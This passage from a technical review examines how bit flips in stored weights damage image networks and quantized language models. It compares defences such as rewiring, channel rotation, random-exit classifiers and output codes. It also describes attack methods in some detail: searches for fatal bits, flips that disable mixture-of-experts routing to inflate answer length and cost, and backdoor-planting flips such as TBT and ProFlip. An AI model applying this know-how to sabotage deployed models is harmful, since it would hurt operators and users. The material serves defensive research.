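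Size looks more helpful in language models. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, flipped between 50 and 10,000 bits in quantized models of different sizes. After 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had an accuracy of 4.8%, compared with 58.4% for one with 70 billion. They attribute the difference to redundancy in the larger model.

Much of the larger model's advantage could come from spreading the same number of flips over more parameters. Five thousand flips are one for every 300,000 parameters in the small model, but one for every 14 million in the 70-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model reaches that lower density at 500 flips, where its accuracy was 40.7%. The 70-billion model scored about 18 points higher at the same density, but it may well have started out more accurate, and Yan and colleagues don't report each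 model's accuracy before the flips.

Yan and colleagues also don't state how they picked the 5,000 bits. Their 7-billion-parameter model fell to 15.3% after those flips, whereas Liu and Chen flipped about 16 million random bits in each trial on Qwen2.5-7B, and perplexity stayed below 100 in 96.6% of trials. Either Yan and colleagues chose damaging bits, or some of their flips hit floating-point values such as scales, which Liu and Chen had excluded. The 15.3% result is therefore weak evidence about random faults in integer weights.

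The two findings are compatible. In FP32, one flip can produce a value so large that no number of unaffected neurons can outweigh it. Hong and colleagues estimate that a random flip has at least a 1.3% chance of seriously damaging VGG-16. Widening the network won't lower that chance if the share of vulnerable parameters stays the same. In a quantized model, most flips cause modest errors, and a larger model has more intact weights to average them out.

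Neither case removes single points of failure. Liu and Chen's trials implied very roughly 115 fatal bits among the 52 billion exposed bits of Qwen2.5-7B. An attempt that flips 5,000 bits at random would hit a fatal bit about once in 90,000 tries, but an attacker who can locate and flip a fatal bit needs only one. Yan and colleagues themselves report a single flip that reduced a model's accuracy from 73.5% to zero.

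*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* reports an equally wide gap between random and chosen flips of sign bits. A hundred random sign flips in the early blocks of Qwen3-4B lowered its accuracy on maths problems from 86% to 80%. Four chosen flips removed 95% of its accuracy.

### Comparing families of image networks

The same sign-bit study compares architectures across 48 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. It ranks weights either by size alone or by size combined with gradient information from a single run on random input. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network lost after ten flips.

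| Network | Clean accuracy | Loss, ranked by size | Loss, with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.1% | 61.1% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.8% | 28.4% | 60.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.3% | 61.5% | 99.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 85.9% | 22.2% | 99.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 51.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 32.4% | 32.4% |

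A network's family does not indicate how well it will survive faults. ConvNeXt-Base survived them better than EfficientNet-B0, but under the second ranking ConvNeXt-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Large lost nearly all their accuracy, while EfficientNet-B7 kept almost three quarters of its own.

The paper reports no clear link between network size and fault resistance. EfficientNet-B7 and ResNet-152, the largest members of their families in the study, held up best in this table, but ConvNeXt-Large did worse than ConvNeXt-Base.

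Choosing a network from these numbers would be risky. ResNet-50 looked fairly safe when bits were picked using weight size alone, losing 6.7% of its accuracy after one flip, but it lost 99.4% after a single flip picked using the gradient ranking. ResNet-152 may have a similarly damaging bit that wasn't identified by either ranking. The losses also vary erratically with the number of flips. EfficientNet-B4 lost 99.9% of its accuracy after seven flips, 9.2% after eight and 99.9% after ten. Every loss listed for EfficientNet-B7 under the weight-size ranking is a multiple of half a percentage point, unlike those of most other networks, so those values may be approximations.

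### What skip connections change

Many of these networks have skip connections, so a block with input x outputs x + g(x), where g(x) is what the block's layers compute. An error in x therefore reaches later layers at full size, whereas a network without skip connections might have shrunk it.

The same sum can limit damage. If a block in the middle of the network fails and outputs zeros, the following blocks still receive x, whereas in a plain chain they would receive nothing useful.

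This suggests that a weight deep inside a middle block should usually matter less, because it affects only one term of a long sum. The more dangerous weights should be those that write large values into the skip path early on, and those in the first layers, before any skip connection begins. The fatal bits that Guo and colleagues found in Llama fit this pattern, since most were in the early down projections that write to the skip path. Results for ShuffleNetV2, an image network that passes half its channels around most blocks unchanged, also fit. Five chosen sign flips in its first ten layers removed 99.8% of its accuracy, compared with 0.17% in its last ten.

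Early layers can also be fragile in networks without skip connections, because every later layer depends on their output. A proper test would involve training the same network with and without skip connections and then attacking both versions. None of these studies did this.

### Letting a search choose the connections

A designer can also search for a new network instead of comparing existing ones. *FTT-NAS* (Ning, Ge and colleagues, 2020) automated this search for small image classifiers. Its networks stack two kinds of cell, one that keeps the image size and one that reduces it. Each cell has two inputs and four further nodes. Each of those four nodes takes two earlier results, applies one of 11 operations to each, and adds the outputs. The operations include a convolution, pooling, a plain skip and nothing at all. This gives about 9.5 × 10^24 possible networks.

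The search works as follows:

1. A controller, itself a small neural network, proposes an architecture.
2. The architecture borrows its weights from one large shared network, so it doesn't need training from scratch.
3. The search measures accuracy with and without random faults and combines the two into a score.
4. The controller learns to propose architectures that score higher, while the shared weights go on training with faults injected.

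Ning and colleagues searched separately for architectures that resist two kinds of fault. Arithmetic faults add or subtract a random power of two from a computed value, and are more likely when the value takes more multiplications to compute. Weight faults fix a stored weight at zero or at the largest magnitude its layer can represent, as defective cells do in an experimental type of memory chip. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with an arithmetic fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per multiplication, or with weight faults in 8% of the weights. All the networks were trained with faults.

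| Faults | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | MobileNet-V2 | 2.30 million | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| Arithmetic | ResNet-18 | 11.16 million | 79.2% | 60.6% |
| Arithmetic | Found by search | 0.65 million | 88.6% | 86.2% |
| Weight | MobileNet-V2 | 2.30 million | 86.3% | 35.7% |
| Weight | ResNet-18 | 11.16 million | 92.0% | 60.8% |
| Weight | Found by search | 2.71 million | 90.8% | 69.6% |
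| Weight | Found by search, twice as wide | 10.78 million | 92.1% | 79.3% |

The network found for arithmetic faults beat MobileNet-V2 by 18 points with less than a third of the parameters, although it needed about a third more computation. At three times the fault rate, its lead shrank to three points.

In the weight-fault test, training contributed more than architecture. An ordinary ResNet-18 had 17.8% accuracy with 8% of its weights stuck, and training with faults raised this to 60.8%. Using an architecture found by search added another nine points. When Ning and colleagues ran the search without fault training, the resulting network was barely better than an ordinary ResNet-18 with 8% of weights stuck, and worse with 4% stuck. They also trained five random architectures from the same search space. The best reached 64.0%, against 68.5% for the searched architecture in that comparison,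 so the search itself added about five points.

Width helps most in the last row. Both versions had 8% of their weights stuck, so the wider network had about four times as many faults but still scored ten points higher. The faults were bounded, the network had trained with them, and the wider version could average over more intact weights. Dilution can't explain the gain, because the same share of weights was stuck in both versions. The wider version also needed four times the computation.

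The search for networks that tolerate arithmetic faults tended to select separable convolutions, which filter each channel on its own and then mix the channels. An ordinary 3×3 convolution that reads 64 channels needs 576 multiplications per output, while the separable version needs 9 + 64 = 73, so there are fewer operations in which a fault can occur. The search for networks that tolerate weight faults tended to select ordinary convolutions. Ning and colleagues suspect this is because ordinary convolutions have smaller weights. In a test network, the average magnitude was about 0.04 in ordinary 3×3 filters and 0.14 in single-channel ones, so a weight stuck at its layer's maximum probably has a smaller error in an ordinary filter.

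The connections seem to matter as well. Ning and colleagues replaced every operation in their arithmetic-fault network with the best single one, and built five random networks from that operation alone. None of these networks scored above 77.5%, compared with 86.2% for the original. The combination of wiring and operations is therefore important, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

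All of these faults were random, so the results may not hold against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. The weight-fault network also beat its rivals under random bit flips, a kind of fault it hadn't trained on. MobileNet-V2 is built from separable convolutions, which did well under arithmetic faults, but in the sign-bit study it lost 99.8% of its accuracy after one chosen flip. A single-channel 3×3 filter has only nine weights, so each one strongly affects its channel's output.

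### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models use a different kind of wiring, called mixture of experts. Each such layer contains many alternative subnetworks (the experts) and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's activations h by a weight matrix to score every expert, then keeps the k highest-scoring ones. The layer outputs the weighted sum of their results, Σ g_i E_i(h), where g_i is the weight given to expert i's output E_i(h).

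Routing each token to only a few experts did not contain the damage in the sign-bit study's test of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token. Two chosen sign flips, in two different experts, reduced the model's accuracy on 50 maths problems from 78% to zero. In a related test with one exponent flip, the model sent only about 4% of tokens to the damaged expert, but its answer was gibberish from the first word.

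Attention can spread an error from a token routed to the damaged expert to every later token, because later tokens use the results of earlier ones. If each token had an independent 4% chance of being routed to that expert, a 100-token prompt would have a more than 98% chance of including at least one such token.

The router adds a second weakness. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer's router uses 2,048 activations per token to score 128 experts, which takes about 262,000 weights. Across the 48 layers, these weights total about 12.6 million, or 0.04% of the model, yet they determine which experts process each token. A small error in a score can also swap one expert for another. If a router selects two experts and the top scores are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, lowering the second score by 0.2 replaces that expert completely, whereas an error of 0.2 in an ordinary activation might have no noticeable effect.

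Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* that some model functions depend on very few experts. In the models they studied, certain experts are rarely active on ordinary tokens but often active when the model produces the token that ends its answer. With these experts switched off, a model may keep writing until it reaches its length limit, which costs whoever pays for the tokens more money. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, switching off 25 selected experts lengthened answers by 177% to 556%, depending on the task, while switching off 50 random experts lengthened them by at most 12%.

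Bit flips in the router had the same effect on GPT-OSS. This model adds a fixed bias to each expert's score, so one corrupted bias can exclude an expert on every token. With 75 flips in total, its accuracy in sorting news stories fell only from 80% to 79%, which an operator would hardly notice, but the score for its summaries fell from 0.199 to 0.065.

The attack was cruder on other models. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, flips aimed at 40 experts produced very long answers, but the text was nonsense and accuracy on sentiment questions fell from 91.9% to zero. The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off by hand. Two of the 16 results account for 70% of that average, and both come from a task whose normal answer is a short label. Lin and colleagues simulated the flips and did not carry out the attack on real hardware.

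A designer could make routing less sensitive, for example by limiting how far any stored value can move an expert's score. The router is also small enough to protect separately. But neither measure would have stopped the two flips that ruined Qwen3, because both flips were in the experts.

### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a network by removing weights it can do without. In terms of the neuron bound, it uses up the margin between ε′ and ε. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out that if some neurons can fail without affecting the result, the designer could have left them out.

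Pruning is closely related to bit flips, and *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* takes its rankings from pruning research. Near the end of training, the gradient is almost zero, so changing one weight by Δ raises the loss by about ½HΔ², where H measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Removing a weight w means Δ = −w, which raises the loss by ½Hw². Flipping its sign means Δ = −2w, which raises the loss by 2Hw², four times as much. Pruning removes the weights whose removal raises the loss least, and by this estimate flipping their signs also does the least harm.

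A pruned network should therefore keep all the bits whose flips do the most damage, so pruning alone should not help against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip, and it may remove some redundancy. If a fixed number of random flips hits the network, more of them will land on important weights after pruning, but at a fixed error rate those weights will receive about as many flips as before. These predictions come from the formula and still need to be tested by attacking a network before and after pruning.

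How the software stores a pruned network also affects how well the network survives faults. If the software keeps removed weights in memory as zeros, a bit flip can make one nonzero again. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit of a stored zero produces 2, which is larger than almost any trained weight. Deleting the zeros avoids this, but the software must then store the position of each remaining weight, and a flip in a position moves a weight to the wrong place.

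A designer can use the same ranking to choose which weights to protect. When progressive bit search could flip up to ten bits, shielding 250 of ResNet-50's parameters reduced the accuracy lost from 94% to 39%, and shielding 1% of them reduced it to 1.3%. This works less well in a small network with little spare capacity. The paper describes shielding 1% as enough to nullify the attack on every model, but its results show that MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy.

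## Can the effect of each weight be spread over the whole layer?

Shielding a network's most important weights works only if the operator has memory that an attacker can't reach. A designer could instead make those weights less important, so that no handful of weights decides the output. Two methods do this to a trained transformer without retraining it. One copies critical weights into connections that the network hardly uses, and the other mixes the weights within a layer.

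### Sharing the work with idle connections

The error from a corrupted weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies, and so is the gradient that an attacker uses to find the weight. *Forget and Rewire* (Nazari, Makrani and colleagues, 2024) reduces both by splitting a large activation between several connections.

Suppose a neuron adds up three products. Its activations are 4, 0 and 3, and its weights are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so the sum is 2 + 0 + 1.2 = 3.2. The second connection contributes nothing. The method overwrites its weight with a copy of the first one and sends half of the first activation down each connection:

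2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.2

A fault that adds 1.28 to the first weight now changes the sum by 2.56 instead of 5.12. The weight that used to be third now has the largest activation, so an attacker who ranks weights by gradient will probably pick it.

The full procedure repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of inputs through the model and find the weight with the largest gradient.
2. In the same layer, find neurons whose activations stay close to zero on that batch.
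3. Disconnect those neurons from the output in question, fill their places with copies of the critical weight, and divide the critical activation among the copies.
4. Check the accuracy and simulate an attack, then start again with fresh gradients.

The search for connections took between 9 and 237 hours, depending on the model. The rewired neuron matches the original exactly only while the idle activation is zero. If an unusual input raised the second activation in the example to 1, the rewired neuron would lose the 0.1 that the original would add. Nazari and colleagues measured accuracy losses of 0.1 points on handwritten digits, 1.14 and 1.35 on two sets of small images, 1.97 on ImageNet and 1.82 on a text task. More varied batches reduced the loss, but the team suspects that using them also weakens the defence against attacks aimed at particular classes.

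### How much rewiring helps depends on what the attacker knows

The flip counts come from three small vision transformers with 3 to 19 million parameters. The "unaware" attacker in the table plans the attack on an ordinary copy of the model. The "aware" attacker knows about the rewiring and can compute gradients on the deployed model, but doesn't know which connections changed.

| Task | Attacker | Accuracy lost | Flips, ordinary model | Flips, rewired model |
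|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Unaware | about 32 points | 75 | 282 |
| MNIST | Aware | about 32 points | 38 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unaware | about 36 points | 112 | 371 |
| CIFAR-10 | Aware | about 36 points | 86 | 210 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unaware | about 27 points | 108 | 562 |
| CIFAR-100 | Aware | about 28 points | 89 | 370 |

The unaware attacker needed 3.3 to 5.2 times as many flips, and the aware one 2.4 to 4.2 times as many. A third attacker, who also had the list of rewired connections, needed only 1.68 times as many, even though the researchers had rewired 15% of each layer's parameters and set the method to split activations five ways. Only this modest gain doesn't depend on secrecy. Nazari and colleagues consider the third attacker very rare, because the operator would keep the list in secure storage on the chip.

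The counts also seem to apply to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. The paper presents weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, where one exponent flip can destroy a model, but it excludes such flips because they cause undefined outputs that are easy to notice. Splitting an activation five ways would offset little of the error from a weight that a flip has multiplied by 2^128.

The same experiments also compared pruned and unpruned networks, which helps test the sign-flip formula. Removing 20% of the network after training lowered the number of flips needed for a ten-point loss from 13 to 11 on MNIST, from 16 to 14 on CIFAR-10 and from 20 to 17 on CIFAR-100. These differences are smaller than the spread between runs, but they fit the prediction that pruning doesn't help against chosen flips. Rewired networks without pruning or dropout needed 46, 51 and 58 flips for the same loss on the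 three datasets, compared with 13, 15 and 19 for ordinary networks.

Rewiring a few connections also made the models slightly harder to fool with ordinary adversarial examples (altered images), but when more connections were rewired, an attacker needed fewer steps to find an image that worked. Nazari and colleagues suggest that the extra paths may carry a disturbance in the input further into the network.

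A practical weakness of rewiring is that it works one connection at a time. The outlier channel behind the single point of failure in Qwen2.5-7B feeds more than 17,000 weights in its layer, and each would need its own idle partners. The software must also redirect activations on every query. *FaRAccel* (Nazari, Latibari and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from an overlapping team, describes the resulting speed and memory overheads as non-negligible.

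### Rotating a layer

Rotation deals with all the weights on a channel at once. It uses an orthogonal matrix, a square matrix Q for which QQᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Inserting QQᵀ between a layer's activations X and weights W therefore has no effect:

XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The operator computes QᵀW once and stores it in place of W. On each query, the software multiplies the activations by Q before they enter the layer. Each stored number combines many original weights.

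With two channels, the matrix has 1/√2 in every position except the bottom right, which holds −1/√2. It turns a pair of activations (a, b) into

((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

Activations of 6 and 0.2 with weights of 0.3 and 0.5 give an output of 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9. After rotation, the activations are about 4.38 and 4.10, the weights are about 0.57 and −0.14, and the output is 2.48 − 0.58 = 1.9 again.

If a bit flip adds 1.28 to one weight in the original pair, the error is 7.7 on the outlier channel and 0.26 on the quiet one. In the rotated pair, the error is 5.6 on one channel and 5.2 on the other. Rotation therefore improves the worst case a little but makes the mild case almost as bad.

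This is a poor tradeoff with two channels, but it improves with more. Combining two pairs spreads the outlier over four channels, combining two groups of four spreads it over eight, and so on. Each doubling divides the share on each channel by √2. In a layer with 4,096 channels, twelve doublings reach every channel. Liu and Chen found a fatal bit in Llama-2-7B on a channel that reached 9.44. Spreading that value evenly leaves 9.44/√4,096, or about 0.15, on each channel.

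This 0.15 is only the outlier's share. The other channels' values get mixed in too, and Liu and Chen don't claim that the largest activation always shrinks. If the other 4,095 channels had a typical size of 0.2, the mixed channels would have a typical size of about 0.25. A flip that changed a weight by 1.28 would then usually cause an error of about 0.3, whichever channel it hit, compared with 12 on the original outlier channel.

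Rotation does not, by itself, lower the average damage from random flips. The main term in Bacellar and colleagues' expected-error formula depends on the sum of the squared activations, which an orthogonal matrix leaves unchanged. In the two-channel example, the sum is 36.04 before and after rotation. Rotation turns rare, very large errors into frequent small ones, which a network can usually tolerate. It also tends to even out the weights, which may reduce the error from the worst flip.

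Spreading the weights should also help where clipping can't, as with the critical weight in Llama-7B. Full mixing spreads that weight's contribution over thousands of stored numbers, so losing any one of them would remove only a small part of it. Nobody seems to have tested this on that weight.

### Mixing the sensitive channels more deeply

Mixing everything with everything takes work on each query, so Liu and Chen mix most channels only partly. They run 128 passages of ordinary text through the model and record the largest value m that each channel carries. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of these values across the layer, a channel counts as highly sensitive if m exceeds the largest of μ + 6σ, 2μ and 1.0. They then do the following:

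1. Sort the channels from most to least sensitive.
2. Assign each channel a depth d, which means that its values will spread over 2^d channels and shrink by a factor of 2^(d/2).
3. Mix the channels in pairs, using the two-channel rotation above, until each one reaches at least its assigned depth.
4. Multiply the results by a fixed random pattern of +1 and −1.

In a layer with 4,096 channels, the most sensitive channels get the full depth of 12. The least sensitive get a depth of 5, so each shares its values with 31 others. Channels in between get a depth that rises with the logarithm of m. At the setting for larger models, a channel at half the sensitivity threshold gets depth 8 and spreads over 256 channels. Some channels are mixed more deeply than the depth assigned to them because the mixing acts on whole groups.

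If a layer's width isn't a power of two, the method cuts it into pieces that are. A layer of Qwen2.5-7B with 3,584 channels splits into pieces of 2,048, 1,024 and 512. Its outlier of 141 therefore spreads over 2,048 channels, which leaves about 3.1 on each. That's still large by the standards of the other models.

The identity XW = (XQ)(QᵀW) holds exactly only in exact arithmetic. The entries of QᵀW rarely fall on the INT8 grid, so the operator has to quantize them again, which introduces different rounding errors. The effect is small at 8 bits. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) used rotation to compress language models, because outliers also make activations hard to store in few bits. Their rotated Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.50 with 8-bit weights, activations and cache, compared with 5.47 for the original in FP16. At 4 bits, the perplexity was 8.37 with simple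 rounding and 6.10 with a more careful rounding method.

### Random flips

QuaRot removes outliers by mixing every channel fully, so Liu and Chen tested it as a defence, although it was not designed as one. They compared it with Forget and Rewire and their own method. They flipped each INT8 weight bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000, ran 1,000 trials per model, and counted a trial as a failure if perplexity exceeded 100. The last three columns give the highest perplexity in any trial.

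| Model | Failures, undefended | Worst, undefended | Worst, rewired | Worst, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.2% | 226 | 30.4 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1% | 153 | 20.4 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1% | 934 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 32,500 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

None of the defended models failed in any trial. For the first three models, that alone proves little, because an undefended model that fails once in a thousand trials would complete another thousand without failing about 37% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between 34 failures and none is too large to be luck. The worst-case perplexities are better evidence because all the designs were tested with the same random seeds, and rotation eliminated the extreme results in every model. Even so, 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

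QuaRot's worst results were slightly lower than Liu and Chen's on all four models, by at most 0.05. Against random flips, carefully choosing which channels to mix therefore brought no visible benefit over mixing them all.

### Chosen flips

The attackers in the next test ran progressive bit search on the deployed weights without knowing the rotation. Liu and Chen ran a new search on each defended model, so the attack didn't target the old locations of the sensitive bits. Rotation is linear and doesn't distort gradients, so this search shouldn't be affected by the misleading gradients that cast doubt on the flip counts of binary networks.

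The eight undefended models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 bit flips. Forget and Rewire raised the count on six models, but every rewired model still passed that threshold within 46 flips. With Liu and Chen's rotation, the models stayed below it for at least 79 flips, and most were still below it when the test stopped at 100 flips. Llama-2-7B ended with a perplexity of 5.31 and Qwen2.5-7B with 6.84, not far from the 5.18 and 6.13 of the undamaged, undefended versions. OPT-125M, the smallest model, reached a perplexity of 139.

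The comparison puts Forget and Rewire at some disadvantage. Liu and Chen used a rewiring ratio of 0.05% to limit overhead on large models, whereas the original experiments rewired 10% to 15% of the parameters in each layer. With a higher ratio, the defense might have lasted longer but reduced accuracy and speed more.

The rotated Qwen2.5-7B also kept its ability to answer questions. After 100 flips, it answered 71.5% of questions correctly on four exam subjects, 72% on a test of everyday situations and 84% on one of physical common sense. The QuaRot version scored 71.25%, 73% and 85%. The last two tests had 100 questions each, so each of those gaps is one question. The search had picked the flips to raise perplexity, and an attacker who wanted to ruin exam answers might pick different ones.

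QuaRot matched Liu and Chen's method on the larger models and fell behind only on some of the small ones, where its perplexity eventually passed 100. Liu and Chen's advantage on those small models is less secure than it looks, because they tuned their method for small models using results under this same attack. They adjusted β, which controls how many channels get deeper mixing. SmolLM2-360M had a perplexity of 33 after 100 flips with β at 0.15, but it had passed 1,000 by 50 flips with β at 0.30, the value they use for larger models.

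A lower β means more mixing, which helped the small models. QuaRot mixes everything, so it should have done at least as well, but it did worse. This may be partly because of how it handles awkward layer widths, or the difference may be chance, given how much flip counts varied between copies of one network in the experiments of Hector and colleagues.

### Do the outliers really explain it?

Rotation might help only because it shuffles the weights. To test this, Liu and Chen built a control version that did the same amount of mixing but assigned depths to channels at random, so an outlier could get the minimum depth. In a layer with 4,096 channels, a value of 9.44 at that depth would leave about 1.7 on each of 32 channels, eleven times as much as with full mixing.

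The control did worse in all 12 combinations of model and setting. After 100 flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of about 181,000 with random depths and 5.31 with the proper ones. For SmolLM2-360M, the perplexities were 9 × 10^18 and 33. The two versions performed almost equally well before the attack. These results are the strongest evidence so far that activation outliers cause much of a language model's fragility, because the control changed only which channels got the deep mixing.

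Partial mixing also carries a risk, because the method identifies a channel as sensitive only if it was active on the sample text. If another kind of input produced a large value on a channel that had been inactive, that channel would have only shallow mixing. Liu and Chen raise this concern about models that also take images, which they haven't tested. QuaRot avoids the problem because it doesn't need to identify sensitive channels.

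Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) also arrived at rotation in *CREATE*, while trying to save energy by running a Minecraft-playing agent at a lower supply voltage, which causes arithmetic errors. The agent has a language model that plans and a smaller network that controls each movement. The planner broke down at error rates that the controller could tolerate, and the researchers traced this to activation outliers combined with the normalization steps that follow.

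Xie and colleagues had already added a circuit that removes abnormally large values. At 0.85 volts, slightly below the normal 0.9, it missed some errors because they fell within the range of ordinary activations, so they rotated the planner's weights to even out the activations. They report that the whole system uses 40.6% less energy for computation, but this figure combines three techniques and doesn't show what rotation contributed. They also assumed that memory was free of faults. Still, their diagnosis matches Liu and Chen's, and it suggests that rotation and range restriction could work well together, because a single bound per layer can be close to the normal values once no channel needs a far wider range than the rest.

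### An attacker who knows the rotation

Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who has the complete rotation. For each of the three single points of failure they had verified in undefended models, they asked how many stored bits this attacker would have to change to cause the same failure in the defended version.

| Model | Undefended | Rewired | Liu and Chen's rotation | QuaRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
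| OPT-125M | 1 | 1 | 1,906 | 2,714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 6,133 | 12,341 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 6 | 12,197 | 12,264 |

These numbers follow from the mathematics, because changing one entry of W changes many entries of QᵀW by a small amount. The original flip in Llama-2-7B moved one integer by 128. Spread over 4,096 weights, that change moves each weight by about 2 steps if the scale stays the same, and in practice it took about three bit changes per weight. Liu and Chen's counts for the other two models are lower than QuaRot's mainly because their method cuts the layer into pieces. In OPT-125M, for example, their method spread the flip over 512 weights, and QuaRot spread it over 767.

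An attacker doesn't need to recreate the known failure, though, because any other set of flips that ruins the model would do. Liu and Chen say that their counts are not a lower bound on the number of bit changes an attack needs, and their results confirm it. Recreating the known failure in the rotated OPT-125M takes 1,906 bit changes, but progressive bit search pushed the same model's perplexity above 100 with fewer than 100 bit changes.

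A rough estimate suggests the same for the larger models. When full mixing divides an outlier by 64, each top-bit flip causes about a 64th of the original error. If the errors from several flips all pushed one output in the same direction, about 64 of them could match the original error. Progressive bit search found nothing so effective in Llama-2-7B, but it can miss such combinations. Nobody has yet reported a search that uses knowledge of the rotation to look for the new attack that needs the fewest flips. Until someone does, the safest reading is that rotation removes the single points of failure Liu and Chen checked and raises the number of flips an attack needs from a few to at least several dozen.

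### Which numbers rotation covers

In all their tests, Liu and Chen exposed only the INT8 weights of linear layers. They assumed that everything else was safe, including the rotation's own stored data (the channel order, depths and sign pattern).

Rotation doesn't extend directly to the normalization weights. A normalization step divides the activations by a measure of their overall size, then multiplies each channel by its own stored weight. In the version that most recent language models use, rotation doesn't affect the division because it leaves the overall size unchanged. But the multiplication gives a different result if it comes after the rotation. For example, if two channels both carry 1 and have normalization weights of 2 and 1, multiplying first gives (2, 1), which rotates to about (2.12, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which becomes (2.83, 0) after multiplication.

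Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the normalization weights into the next layer's weights before rotating. The normalization step then has no weights to corrupt. Liu and Chen keep these weights where they are, so a bit flip in them does as much harm as in the undefended model. Because the rotated layer computes the same function as the original, it passes on a wrong activation from an earlier step just as the original would.

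## Do extra exits, coded outputs or shifting layouts deny the attacker a target?

Finding which bits to flip takes far longer than answering a query, so attackers search in advance on a copy of the network. The list they produce is useful only if the deployed network still matches the copy when the flips happen. A designer can make the list outdated by varying which layer gives the answer or by moving the weights in memory. Changing how the outputs encode the answer can increase the number of bits the attacker must flip.

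### Answering from a random exit

Many targeted attacks flip bits only in the last layer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Aegis*, gave the network other places to answer from. They attached small extra classifiers, called exits, to the hidden layers and trained them without changing the original weights. Each query then goes like this:

1. The software draws three to five exits at random. The original last layer is one of the candidates.
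2. The network runs until it reaches the first drawn exit, which predicts a class.
3. If the exit's confidence is above a threshold (80% to 95%, depending on the network), the software returns that prediction and stops. Otherwise the network runs on to the next drawn exit.
4. If no drawn exit is confident enough, the deepest one decides.

Suppose a network has 15 exits and draws three at random for each query. The last layer is drawn for only 20% of queries, and its output is used only if the other two exits have low confidence, so flips confined to that layer can affect at most that share of queries. A flip in a hidden layer is harder to avoid because it changes the input of every later exit, but earlier exits still give their normal answers.

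To prepare the exits for such damage, Wang's team flipped the bits with the largest gradients in a copy of the network, then trained each exit on a mixture of corrupted and normal activations. This lowered the success rate of one attack by 2 to 13 percentage points.

Choosing the exit at random matters more than adding exits. Earlier multi-exit networks, built to save time, always stopped at the first exit that gave a confident prediction. In one VGG-16 of that kind, three exits handled more than 75% of the queries, so an attacker could concentrate on those three. Random choice spreads the queries almost evenly across the exits.

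The team tested three targeted attacks on ResNet-32 and VGG-16, each trained on four image datasets. Two of the attacks, TBT and ProFlip, plant a backdoor that makes the network assign the attacker's chosen class to any picture with a certain patch. TBT changes only the last layer, while ProFlip can change any layer. The third, TA-LBF, changes the last layer to make the network misclassify one particular picture. The table shows how often each attack succeeded with at most 50 bit flips, averaged over the eight combinations of network and dataset. The adapted attacker knows everything except the random draws and looks for bits that affect all the exits.

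| Attack | No defence | Fixed exits | Aegis | Fixed exits, adapted attacker | Aegis, adapted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 80% | 38% | 17% | 72% | 41% |
| ProFlip | 88% | 53% | 22% | 75% | 37% |
| TA-LBF | 81% | 26% | 10% | 93% | 31% |

Fixed exits gave little protection once the attacker adapted. Aegis kept the average rates at about half the undefended rates or less, although the worst single result was 60.8%. These rates are for single queries, and an attacker who can send the same picture again gets a new draw each time. If every try had an independent 41% chance, three tries would succeed about 79% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because some pictures might fail at every exit.

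In the same experiments, the binary network RA-BNN lowered TBT's average success rate to 52% but raised TA-LBF's to 99%. A design that withstands thousands of untargeted bit flips can therefore be easier to fool on a chosen picture.

Aegis also gave some protection against untargeted attacks. It multiplied the number of flips needed by 2 to 5 in six of the eight networks, and by 26 and 38 in the other two. But its exits all depend on the early layers, and when Abumandour and colleagues targeted tensors that feed nearly every exit, they needed a median of only six flips instead of four. Wang and colleagues restricted ProFlip to the first three layers, where it succeeded 23% to 52% of the time and lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 6 to 28 points. They argue that such a drop makes the attack easy to notice, but it would serve an attacker who wants to wreck the network.

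Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.0 points. The exits increased the size of VGG-16 from 58.3 to 65.6 MB, but more than tripled that of the smaller ResNet-32, from 1.9 to 6.1 MB. Average running time on two small devices fell to 46–59% of the original because most queries stopped early.

### Giving each class a codeword

An ordinary classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the highest output. The last-layer weights behind the "cat" output affect no other output, so an attacker can change them to raise that output without disturbing the rest. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2022), in *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching*, instead gave each class a codeword of N values, each +1 or −1. A tanh function keeps each of the network's N outputs between −1 and 1. For each class, the software multiplies the outputs by the codeword, position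 by position, and adds up the products. It then picks the class with the highest total.

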